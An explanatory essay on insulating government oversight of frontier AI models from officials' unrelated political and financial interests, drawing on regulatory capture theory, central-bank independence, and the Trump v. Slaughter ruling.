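# Can government oversight of frontier AI be insulated from officials' other political interests?

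## What it means to insulate AI oversight, and who does the overseeing

Several governments now test the most capable artificial intelligence models before developers release them to the public, and the United States has started to influence who may use them. The officials who do this work also have other concerns. Suppose one of them must decide whether a new model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks may go on sale. Her party faces an election, her budget depends on a minister who has promised economic growth, she used to work for one of the developer's competitors, and her colleagues are negotiating with a foreign government over the chips such models run on. None of this bears on whether the model is safe, but it could affect her decision. Insulating oversight means arranging the work so that such concerns don't influence the decision. The difficulty is doing so without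 creating unaccountable officials.

The United States came close to this situation in 2026. On June 2 President Donald Trump signed an executive order setting up a government review of frontier models before release. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), described the review as voluntary in form but pointed out that it included classified benchmarks under the National Security Agency. Six weeks later Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relayed a CNBC report that the administration was dictating which organizations could use restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed.

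### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. The newest model behind a well-known chatbot is usually one. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, chose a narrower definition: highly capable models, adaptable to many tasks, that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They conceded that this was too imprecise for a regulator to use, and some of them preferred to define the frontier solely by how novel a model's capabilities are. The definition matters for insulation because an official who judges which models are "dangerous enough" has considerable discretion before oversight begins. A fixed threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training, leaves much less room for favors, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to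 get more capability out of the same computing power.

Oversight means that a public body tests, inspects, licenses, restricts or sanctions AI developers and their models. Insulation is any arrangement that makes it harder for an official's unrelated political or financial interests to change an oversight decision. A town could insulate its restaurant inspections, for example, by choosing restaurants at random so that the mayor cannot decide which ones are inspected.

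Formal independence is the protection a regulator has on paper, and actual independence is how far it decides without instruction or fear. A regulator can have much of one and little of the other. An inspector whose contract allows dismissal only for misconduct has formal independence, but she has little actual independence if she waits for a call from town hall before closing any large restaurant. A colleague on a rolling contract who never gets such calls may have more actual independence than she does.

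Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, through money, careers, or reliance on industry information. A restaurant inspector, for example, may hope to manage a restaurant herself, or she may have learned everything she knows about refrigeration from the restaurants' engineers. Politicization happens when a regulator uses its powers, or stays silent, to serve the aims of those in office instead of its stated purpose. A mayor might send the inspector three times in a month to a café that displays his opponent's poster, and never to the one where his campaign holds its dinners.

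The word "unrelated" is central to the definition of insulation. A president who campaigned on light regulation and then regulates lightly is doing what he told voters he would do, and a definition of politicization that covered this would condemn elections as such. A president who goes easy on one donor's model is serving an unrelated interest. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, since the official will probably give the same public reason in both cases. Removing political pressure also has a drawback, because voters cannot easily correct an official whom no politician can pressure.

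In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, reporting duties and possibly licenses for frontier developers, and warned of both regulatory capture and political abuse. They wrote that such powers had "real potential for abuse at the hand of narrow political interests", and at the hands of corrupt or authoritarian regimes. They suggested remedies for capture from other fields, such as rotating officials between posts or making former regulators wait before working for a company they regulated. For political abuse they offered no remedies, and only asked where to put the authority, what checks to place on it, and how little power it could have and still be effective. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so their proposal was a small example of the reliance on industry expertise that they warned about.

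### The bodies that do the overseeing

The US testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department unit that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and has been renamed twice. Its current name follows a September 2026 executive order under which agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order gives both terms the same legal meaning for now, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. CAISSI tests only by agreement. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists CAISSI's duties in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. They include making voluntary agreements with developers and conducting unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and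 chemical weapons. They also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensuring US dominance of international standards. A body that must both promote an industry and police it has a dual mandate, and CAISSI has a mild form of one because it examines American companies' models while representing American commercial interests abroad.

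In Britain the AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, also needs developers' consent to test their models. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), put CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. By contrast, the EU's AI Act allows the EU AI Office, a department of the European Commission, to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. The Commission can also impose fines under the Act.

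Politicians cannot easily use a testing body without compulsory powers against a company they dislike. But companies can decline to deal with such a body, and politicians can redirect it without changing any law. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously in November 2026 that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that findings would be altered or toned down to suit the industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The second argument deserves some weight, because a well-insulated body without funding or influence would do little to protect the public.

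### How other interests reach the decision

A change of administration is one way oversight can shift. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists President Joe Biden's main AI order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took "safety" out of the testing center's name and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported that remark alongside his pledge that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Lutnick saw the change as the end of overly harsh oversight, but someone who thought the earlier rules necessary would see it as oversight going soft.

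A change in which party holds power can also make things harder for companies. After the November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress, Lau, Frame and colleagues tracked lawmakers' promises to investigate AI companies, chip exports and the industry's ties to the White House in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), expected lawmakers to ask whether political or industry pressure had affected licenses for chip sales, and how staffing changes had affected CAISI's independence. Such hearings will probably serve partly as a check on politicization and partly as a way to punish companies that got on well with the other party.

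Officials' commercial ties can also bias oversight. The Associated Press noted that Trump first gave charge of AI policy to two venture capitalists, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who had experience in technology investing but not in evaluating models. Both stepped down in 2026, though Sacks now sits on the president's technology advisory council. Nothing in that history proves that money changed a decision, but an official who has a stake in a company, or hopes to work there, has a reason to pass its model quickly. The same stake also creates a less noticed reason to be strict with other developers, because in a market of five or six, a three-month delay for one is worth a great deal to its rivals.

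Governments also use their oversight powers for other aims, some of which favor leniency. The June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with Trump's declaration that the country refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", so officials who run the review know that a slow or strict one would be unwelcome. Other aims have hurt a particular company. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The dispute was about what the military wanted to buy, not whether Anthropic's models were safe for the public to use.

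Two opinion pieces from 2026 criticized the US government's oversight of AI, one as too weak and the other as too unconstrained. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), written while the review was still a proposal, objected that a review without consequences, which industry executives had helped to design, would not be meaningful oversight. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the executive could pull a model off the market without a statute, published reasons, a set threshold or any route of appeal, and that one senior official had threatened export controls against companies that do not "cooperate". The Cato piece slightly overstates its case, since companies can sometimes turn to the courts, and a federal judge called the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic "Orwellian". Both objections can be right, because without written rules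 on when they must act and when they may not, officials can let a friend's model through and hold up an opponent's.

### Why AI oversight is unusually exposed

Favoritism is harder to detect in AI oversight because there are so few companies to oversee. By May 2026 all five major US developers had testing agreements with the Commerce Department, according to Tom's Hardware. Someone who suspects a bank supervisor of favoritism can compare its treatment of hundreds of similar banks, but five dissimilar developers don't allow that comparison. Every decision also concerns a firm whose chief executive the minister has probably met.

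Much of the evidence is secret. The White House finished its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, went to court for information about the framework. In June, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help the next attacker, and Anderljung and colleagues recommended that few people see developers' sensitive information. But if both the test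 and the result are hidden, outsiders can't tell whether a decision followed the result or ignored it.

The people who can run such tests mostly work for, or come from, the companies that need testing. According to Hatheway, nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power is in private hands. A government that hires from these companies may be accused of capture, but without such hires it may end up with inspectors who cannot do the work. Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up his Anthropic equity to become the testing center's director in April 2026 and was out of the job within four days. Tom's Hardware cited a *Washington Post* report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Observers can therefore disagree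 about whether an objection to such ties reflects a real risk of capture or is a pretext for politicization.

Frontier models are also a defense matter. In May 2026 CAISI, as the center then called itself, said its new agreements allowed testing in classified settings and that evaluators from across the government could take part. It makes sense to involve the NSA when a model can attack computer networks. But the armed forces buy from the companies they help to evaluate, and treating model safety as a security matter changes how decisions get made. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating it as a national security matter requiring executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

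There are also few settled legal standards. The testing center had no permanent basis in statute as of May 2026. The law firm Alston & Bird, in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), advised developers to watch the classified benchmarking process because it would help determine which models the June order covers in practice. The most recent commitments come from a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies. The signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In an older field, a company that thinks an agency has singled it out can argue in court that the agency ignored the criteria in its statute, but an AI developer in the United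 States has hardly any such criteria to cite. Even with a statute, Congress may be limited in how far it can protect the officials who apply it from dismissal, which is the issue in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*.

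## Theory: how officials' other interests bend decisions

Protecting officials from dismissal makes sense only if they decide better with the protection than without it. Economists and political scientists have argued about this for half a century, mostly in relation to railroads, oil and interest rates. Some of their theories offer reasons for a government not to interfere with a regulator, while others suggest that a regulator free from political interference will come under the industry's influence instead.

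### Capture

The economist George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. He analyzed regulation as a market in which industries are the buyers of the state's power to coerce. They can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes (as butter producers wished to do with margarine) or fix prices. An industry usually prefers protection to cash, because new firms would enter to claim a share of the cash. Stigler explained American quotas on oil imports this way. The quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year, and $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to split the cash with every newcomer.

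The sellers are political parties, which need votes and resources. Each favor costs an individual voter so little that studying it isn't worth her time, while the industry has a lot at stake. If a representative refuses favors to ten large industries, all ten will back his opponent, and most of the voters whose money he saved won't notice. According to ProMarket (2021), an economics publication, Stigler took part of this reasoning from Mancur Olson, who argued that a compact group of producers can organize more easily than scattered consumers.

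Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits and farmers wanted high ones. States did allow heavier trucks where farms had more of them, where railroad hauls were so long that trucks hardly competed, and where roads were better. Together, these three factors accounted for about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana went further, capping the payload at 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railroad stations and 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one, a difference that is hard to explain by wear on the road. Stigler acknowledged that a second test, on which occupations got licensing laws early, produced weaker results.

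Later scholars mostly accepted the mechanism but doubted how general it was. A critic in ProMarket listed five weaknesses in the article, beginning with overclaiming. Moss and Carpenter, who edited the book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, concluded that capture comes in degrees. According to a review by Wallach, they also complained that people usually allege capture without trying to establish causation. The economist Sam Peltzman offered a less absolute version, summarized in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). In his version, even rules that do good on balance can protect large companies, because the fixed cost of proving a drug safe, or of complying with the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms, weighs more heavily on small ones.

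Expensive mandatory tests for AI models could have the same effect. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies Stigler's argument to AI law and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Stigler conjectured that a concentrated industry can put more resources into lobbying, and few industries are as concentrated as frontier AI, which has five major American developers. However, Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, noted that technology companies have seldom lobbied for regulation to keep out competitors in recent decades. He still took capture seriously because, even without corruption, regulators in a complex technical field find it hard not to defer to companies that know more than they do.

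*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews models built on the gaps between what companies, regulators and legislatures know. In the basic model, a legislature employs a regulator to watch a company. The company knows its own business, the regulator may discover part of it, and the legislature knows only what the regulator reports. The company gains whenever the regulator discovers something and keeps quiet, so it will pay up to what that silence is worth to it. The payment can be a future job, but the review also covers companies that supply selective information or threaten the regulator.

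Stigler's and Dal Bó's accounts have different implications for insulation. In Stigler's, the industry mainly buys its favors from politicians, so a regulator whom politicians cannot direct is harder to buy. He thought it pointless to preach to the commissioners who favored the railroads, and wrote that reformers would have to reward them on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers. If the company influences the regulator directly, as in Dal Bó's account, protecting her from politicians doesn't stop this and might remove the only people with the power to notice. Stigler's theory also allows for the opposite abuse. He described the state as a threat to every industry as well as a resource, and wrote that it might single out an industry for "alien purposes".

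### Why a government might tie its own hands

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave a reason for limiting officials' freedom even when their motives are good. Suppose a government doesn't want houses in a flood plain and would never build levees to protect empty land. Once people have built houses there, though, the government will prefer to protect them. People know this, so they build. The government makes a sensible decision at every step, but ends up with houses it never wanted and a bill for levees. It would have done better to forbid the building in advance.

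Their main example was inflation. They assumed that unemployment equals n + λ(e − x), where n is its normal rate, e is the inflation people expect, x is the inflation they get, and λ is a positive number. A government that cares about jobs is therefore tempted to push inflation above what people expect, because this lowers unemployment. If n is 5 percent, λ is one half, and people expect 2 percent inflation, a government that produces 4 percent inflation cuts unemployment to 4 percent. But people learn what the government will do and start to expect 4 percent inflation, so e − x becomes zero and unemployment returns to 5 percent, while inflation stays at 4 percent. Kydland and Prescott stressed that officials need not be "stupid or evil" for this to happen.

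In AI oversight, a finished model is like the houses. A government may announce that it will hold back any model that helps attackers too much. By the time testers find such a model, the developer has spent heavily on training it, customers are waiting and a foreign competitor may be close behind, so officials will be tempted to release it with a warning. A developer that expects this has less reason to make the model safe. The same reasoning applies if officials abuse their power over releases. Kydland and Prescott suspected that companies were reluctant to invest in new sources of oil because they expected price controls. Similarly, a developer that expects officials to hold up models from companies they dislike may invest less in models and more in political friendships. In either case, the government could gain by giving up some of its discretion.

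Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when an official departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress's monetary and fiscal rules take effect only after two years. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* extends the argument to bank regulation, where rules also have to hold when breaking them would be convenient. A two-year delay would suit AI badly, because developers release new models every few months and a fixed rule is useful only if it still makes sense when officials apply it.

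Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argued instead that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about curbing inflation than society does, because people will then expect less inflation. The drawback is that such a banker lets employment swing too much when a large shock, such as a jump in oil prices, hits the economy. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on curbing inflation. The AI equivalent would be an official who worries about catastrophic risk more than most voters do. Developers would believe her when she threatened to withhold a model, but she might also withhold one that hospitals or network defenders urgently needed.

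But politicians would have to appoint the central banker, and Rogoff's argument assumes they want what is good for society. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) reworked the theory with a government that picks its central banker to maximize its own chances of reelection.

### Building an agency that the other side cannot use

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that politicians insulate agencies to protect their own policies from future opponents. A majority controls an agency only until it loses an election, and the winners can then turn the same agency to opposite ends. So while it holds power, the majority writes detailed mandates, fixes procedures and deadlines, and gives officials long terms or professional status. These measures also limit the majority's own control, but it accepts this because it expects to be out of office one day.

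Opponents and presidents also shape an agency's design. The majority often needs some of its opponents' votes, and opponents who dislike an agency will ask for extra appeals, vetoes and reviews that keep it weak. Presidents want agencies that they can direct. The resulting agency can be clumsy, because hardly anyone involved was trying to make it effective. The contest continues after the law passes. Moe wrote that an agency's opponents "will constantly be on the lookout for opportunities to impose structures of their own", according to *Moe*, adambrown.info's study notes on his chapter.

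The US testing center fits Moe's theory as an example of missing protection, since no majority had protected it by statute before a new administration took over. Under the theory, a better-protected body might become possible when neither party is confident of controlling the executive for long. The Democratic majorities elected in November 2026 have a motive to insulate AI oversight from the current president, but they would normally need his signature. He has a motive to agree only if he worries about how his successor would use that oversight.

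Written procedures can also help the kind of successor they were meant to restrain. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models a government that adopts AI for its own administrative decisions and sets up standard checks on them. With some probability, an autocrat then takes over the system. Standard checks make blatant abuse easier to catch, but the autocrat can also learn from them exactly what will pass, and so target opponents while staying within the rules. Peterson finds that, beyond a certain point, making the checks more standardized and easier to audit can increase the danger. His model covers AI used inside government, but he notes that many kinds of standardized procedures can be learned in this way. Officials who know which finding justifies delaying a frontier model would know what to look for if the developer were a political opponent.

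### When one task is easier to measure

Officials can also neglect safety without any pressure from a company or a party. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), studied workers who have several duties and limited time. If an employer can measure one duty well and another hardly at all, rewarding the first draws effort away from the second. If a school pays teachers for test scores, they will spend more time on test preparation and perhaps less on encouraging curiosity. The employer may therefore do best to pay a flat wage, even though it could measure some of the work well. It can instead give the measurable duties to one person, with strong rewards, and the remaining duties to another, without such rewards.

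A testing center can count the models it evaluates, the days each evaluation takes and the market share of American developers, but not the attacks it prevents. If its director's reputation depends on speed, she will move staff toward finishing evaluations faster, even if everyone above her sincerely wants safety. The problem is worst in a body that must both promote and police an industry, because successful promotion shows up in sales figures, while successful policing often has no visible result. Protecting the director from dismissal would help only a little, because Congress and the press could still judge the center by visible numbers. Dividing the two duties between separate bodies would probably help more.

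### An illustration: how much insulation can help or hurt

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model would bring the public benefits worth 100 and that its expected harm is H. An official who cares only about the public restricts it when H is above 100. Now suppose that the developer's chief executive finances the opposing party, and that restricting the model is worth 30 to the official politically. She restricts it when H + 30 is above 100, so she wrongly restricts it when H is between 70 and 100.

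The legislature then gives her a fixed term and an office of her own, which cuts the political gain by 80 percent, to 6. But she now depends on the developers for expertise that she used to get from the ministry, and this pulls her by 15 toward permission. She restricts when H + 6 − 15 is above 100, so her threshold is 109. Her error has fallen from 30 to 9 and now favors the industry. If the political gain had been only 5, her threshold without insulation would have been 95. Insulation would have reduced the gain to 1 and added the same pull of 15, raising her threshold to 114 and her error from 5 to 14.

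So insulation helps only where political pressure outweighs the capture it invites. With these numbers, the political gain from restricting has to exceed 12.5 before insulation reduces the error. Politics can also push toward leniency, for instance when the chief executive finances her own party, and then the case for insulation is weaker:

| Political gain | Threshold without insulation | Threshold with insulation | Error without | Error with |
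|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 from restricting | 70 | 109 | 30 | 9 |
| 5 from restricting | 95 | 114 | 5 | 14 |
| 30 from permitting | 130 | 121 | 30 | 21 |
| 5 from permitting | 105 | 116 | 5 | 16 |

When politicians want a model restricted, the political pressure that gets past the insulation partly offsets industry's pressure to permit it. If politicians also want the model permitted, both pressures favor approval, and insulation helps only if the political gain exceeds 18.75. An arrangement that works fairly well against persecution may therefore do much less against favoritism.

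If the expected harms of models are spread evenly around the threshold, the public's loss grows with the square of the error, because a larger error leads to more mistakes and to worse ones. Cutting the error from 30 to 9 then removes about nine-tenths of the loss, while increasing it from 5 to 14 makes the loss almost eight times as large.

The weakest assumption is probably that the pull from industry begins only once the official is insulated. Government testers already rely on developers for access and staff. If the pull of 15 was there from the start, a political gain of 15 from restricting would cancel it, and the official would use the correct threshold of 100 by accident. Insulating her would then raise it to 112. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real official, so we can't use the example to decide whether a particular body needs protection. But it does show that a reformer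 has to estimate the pressure from politicians and from industry together.

### Where the comparison with central banks breaks down

Central banks are the best-known case of governments limiting their own power, and economists have worked out in some detail how to do it. Lars Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* improves on Rogoff's proposal to appoint a banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. It shows that a bank with a well-chosen inflation target and a free choice of methods does better, because it avoids the extra inflation without the wider swings in employment. This result holds as long as unemployment in one period doesn't carry over into the next. Elected politicians can then choose the target and let technicians decide how to reach it.

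This depends on having a measurable target. Anyone can compare a central bank's published target with the official inflation figures and see whether the bank missed it. AI safety has no agreed measure like this. Testers can report how often a model completes a simulated attack, but experts disagree about what such results imply for real-world harm, and a test that was hard last year may be easy now. A year without a catastrophe is also weak evidence, since a rare disaster probably wouldn't have happened that year anyway. An insulated AI regulator could therefore be too lenient or too strict for a long time before anyone could prove it.

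Another difference is that an interest rate applies to the whole economy, while a decision about a frontier model affects one named company. A central banker would find it hard to punish a particular bank by raising rates, but an AI official can delay a particular developer by restricting a single model. This strengthens the case for protecting the official from politicians, but it also gives each company more reason to try to influence her directly.

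Even central banks may not escape such pressure. Piga (2004), in *On the Sources of the Inflation Bias and Output Variability*, modeled interest groups that lobby Congress to pressure the central bank. In the model, if the lobbying is strong enough, no finite degree of independence eliminates the excess inflation.

*How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, from the Boston Fed, describes Susanne Lohmann's 1992 proposal to let the government overrule an inflation-averse central banker if it accepts a penalty for doing so. In AI oversight, the penalty could be publicity. A minister might be allowed to release a model against the testers' advice only if she signed a public order giving her reasons. She could still act in an emergency, but she would face more scrutiny if she released a model as a favor.

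### Money, staff and information

The law professor Rachel Barkow argued in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that most legal argument about independence focuses too narrowly on whether a president can fire the head of an agency. She held that funding, limits on officials' outside employment, and the power to produce information also matter, especially for agencies that protect a scattered public against a well-organized industry. An official with secure tenure can do little if Congress cuts her budget whenever she annoys a large company. She may also go easy on a company she hopes to join later. If she can't gather and publish her own information, she has no way to win public support when the industry attacks her.

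In the illustration, tenure reduces the political gain, while Barkow's other protections mostly reduce the pull from industry. Suppose that good funding and in-house experts cut that pull from 15 to 5. If the political gain from restricting is 30, the insulated official's threshold is 99, which is almost exactly right. If the gain is only 5, her error falls from 5 to 4, whereas the same insulation without the experts raised it to 14. Protecting government testers from dismissal may therefore be less useful than funding them well.

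Funding can be hard to get even with political support. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department unit that enforces export controls on AI chips, which often had support from both parties in Congress but still lacked the funds and modern computer systems to do its job properly. He thinks Congress might underfund even a well-designed AI regulator in the same way. Staffing may be less of an obstacle, since he acknowledges that the British and American institutes had by most accounts hired able people.

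Information is harder to insulate, because developers will share less of it if they fear how officials might use it. Ball points out that developers would need to trust both the AI regulator and any other agency that could obtain their data. A developer that has seen another part of the government punish a competitor has reason to tell testers as little as possible. Politicization can therefore leave testers less informed even if nobody has interfered with a test.

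### Measuring a risk and deciding what to do about it

Ball's deeper objection is that overseeing AI involves political decisions that shouldn't be insulated from politics. Advanced AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and others, who make up some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. A central regulator would give them all a single place to lobby. They could ask it, for example, to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball thinks legislatures should weigh these groups' losses against everyone else's gains, because that is a political task. He argues that politicians can avoid it by leaving it to a regulator that appears purely technical. He admits that these pressures threaten almost any regulation and would affect AI anyway, but thinks they are especially severe when one agency oversees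 a general-purpose technology. He would rather have competing private bodies do the checking, with government authorization.

Much of this is right. Officials cannot work out from test results how many radiology jobs are worth giving up for faster diagnosis, or how much risk of a cyberattack the public should accept for better software. But a government can separate measuring a risk from deciding what to do about it. In the illustration, insulated testers would estimate H, and elected politicians would decide whether 100 is the right value for the benefits and answer to voters for that choice. This resembles Svensson's central bank, except that the politicians make the final decision as well as setting the goal.

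The separation is never complete. Testers judge which dangers matter when they choose what to look for, as when a center examines cyberattacks closely and fraud hardly at all. Their estimates also leave room for interpretation, which pressure from a ministry or a developer could influence. Still, officials who only measure dangers have fewer favors to hand out than officials who grant licenses, and other experts can check their results.

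Publication matters a great deal because it shows voters and courts what to ask about a decision. If testers publish an estimate of 80 and a minister restricts the model anyway, she has to explain the difference of 20. She may have a good reason, or she may be helping her party. In June 2026, officials told the US testing center to stop publishing its assessments, which left voters and courts without the information they need to question such decisions. A statute could require publication, but it would do little good if the president could dismiss the testers for reporting an unwelcome number.

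## Law: what the US Constitution now allows

For most of the past century, Congress could stop a president from dismissing certain officials because he disliked their decisions. The Supreme Court took away most of this power in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Congress can still insulate AI oversight in other ways, but the remaining protections are better at stopping officials from punishing opponents than from favoring friends.

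### The independent commission

Congress usually protected regulators by putting them on a commission. It created the first modern one in 1887 to regulate railroads, and in 1914 it used the same model for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The president nominates five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The statute allowed a president to dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

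These features depend on one another. With five seats and seven-year terms, a term ends about every 17 months, so a president fills about three seats in four years. He can usually gain a majority in time, but he can't replace everyone on taking office. Suppose a commission like this licensed frontier models, and a president wanted it to refuse a license to a company whose chief executive financed his opponents. If a commissioner from his own party voted against him, he would have to wait for her term to end to replace her. If he could dismiss her at will, neither her long term nor the limit on party members would protect her vote.

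The Supreme Court approved the design in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without citing any of the reasons for removal listed in the statute. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay. The justices ruled unanimously for the estate, reasoning that the FTC did not exercise executive power because it mainly helped Congress by filling in the details of laws and helped the courts by hearing cases. Congress later created dozens of similar agencies.

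*How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) describes an independent federal agency as one of the most popular proposals for governing AI. Its example is the 2023 framework of Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, which proposed a licensing system run by an "independent oversight body". Industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress that year. Companies may have wanted a regulator that would not change course after every election. On Stigler's theory of regulation, they may also have wanted licenses to keep out newcomers.

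### Trump v. Slaughter

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chair, and the previous chair resigned, as is customary, which left two members from each party. In March he dismissed both remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or malfeasance. Slaughter sued, and a district judge ruled for her because *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the same agency and the same protection.

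On June 29, 2026, the justices ruled against her, six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC plainly exercises executive power, because it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house and sues in federal court. He reasoned that because the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him. The majority overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

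An AI licensing body would almost certainly fall under this rule. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, and refusing to let a company release its model is a clear example. The ruling made little difference to CAISI, which had no permanent basis in statute. But Congress can no longer give the heads of a future AI regulator the protection against removal that FTC commissioners used to have.

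### The argument about accountability

Roberts's main practical argument was that voters need to know whom to blame. He cited Alexander Hamilton's warning in *The Federalist* that when several people share executive power, the public can't tell who is responsible for a bad decision. If the president controls everyone who executes the law, voters know whom to thank, whom to blame and "whom to fire". A commissioner whom the president can't dismiss breaks the chain James Madison described, in which the lowest officials depend on the president and the president depends on the community.

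Roberts also denied that for-cause protection had kept politics out of agencies. He thought it had only kept the president out, which often left commissioners more subservient to Congress. He supported this by quoting a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices. He also questioned where the protection would end, writing that on Slaughter's view Congress could take over the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, welcomed the decision on similar grounds, complaining that commissioners had set policy and judged disputes affecting millions of people without any meaningful check.

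Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the only power of removal the Constitution mentions is impeachment, which belongs to Congress. Congress and presidents of both parties had accepted for-cause protection for commissioners since 1887. She agreed that officials should answer to the president, but thought that continuity and impartiality matter too and that elected politicians should decide how to balance the three. Commissioners still answered to the president, who often names the chair, influences the budget and could dismiss them for malfeasance. She argued that Congress had protected them from dismissal so that no president could use their agencies to punish enemies and reward allies.

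Roberts's argument has some force for AI. If regulators block a useful medical model, or approve one that helps criminals shut down a power grid, voters can punish a president but not a commissioner. But they can do so only if they can find out what happened. In a passage Roberts quoted, Hamilton listed easy discovery of misconduct as one of the two main protections that a single executive gives the public. As long as the White House keeps its testing framework and the testing center's assessments from the public, voters know the president is responsible but can't tell what to blame him for. They also have to weigh AI against taxes, wars and other issues, and a president in his second term can't run again.

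Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the consequences. Congress had given independent agencies broad powers to write rules and judge cases, perhaps because it thought no president would control them. A president can now use those powers together. Gorsuch wrote that a company out of favor might fend off an investigation by one agency, then face a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution based on a third agency's rules. A president hostile to an AI developer could already direct agencies such as the Commerce Department and the Pentagon, and can now also direct the FTC and the securities regulator.

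### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stay in office while she challenged her removal in court. Trump had announced in August 2025 that he was removing her because of allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Fed governors serve 14-year terms, twice as long as an FTC commissioner's, and the law lets a president remove them only "for cause". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), five of the nine justices held that Trump should have given her notice and a chance to answer the charges, perhaps only in writing. They didn't decide whether the allegations, if true, would justify removing her.

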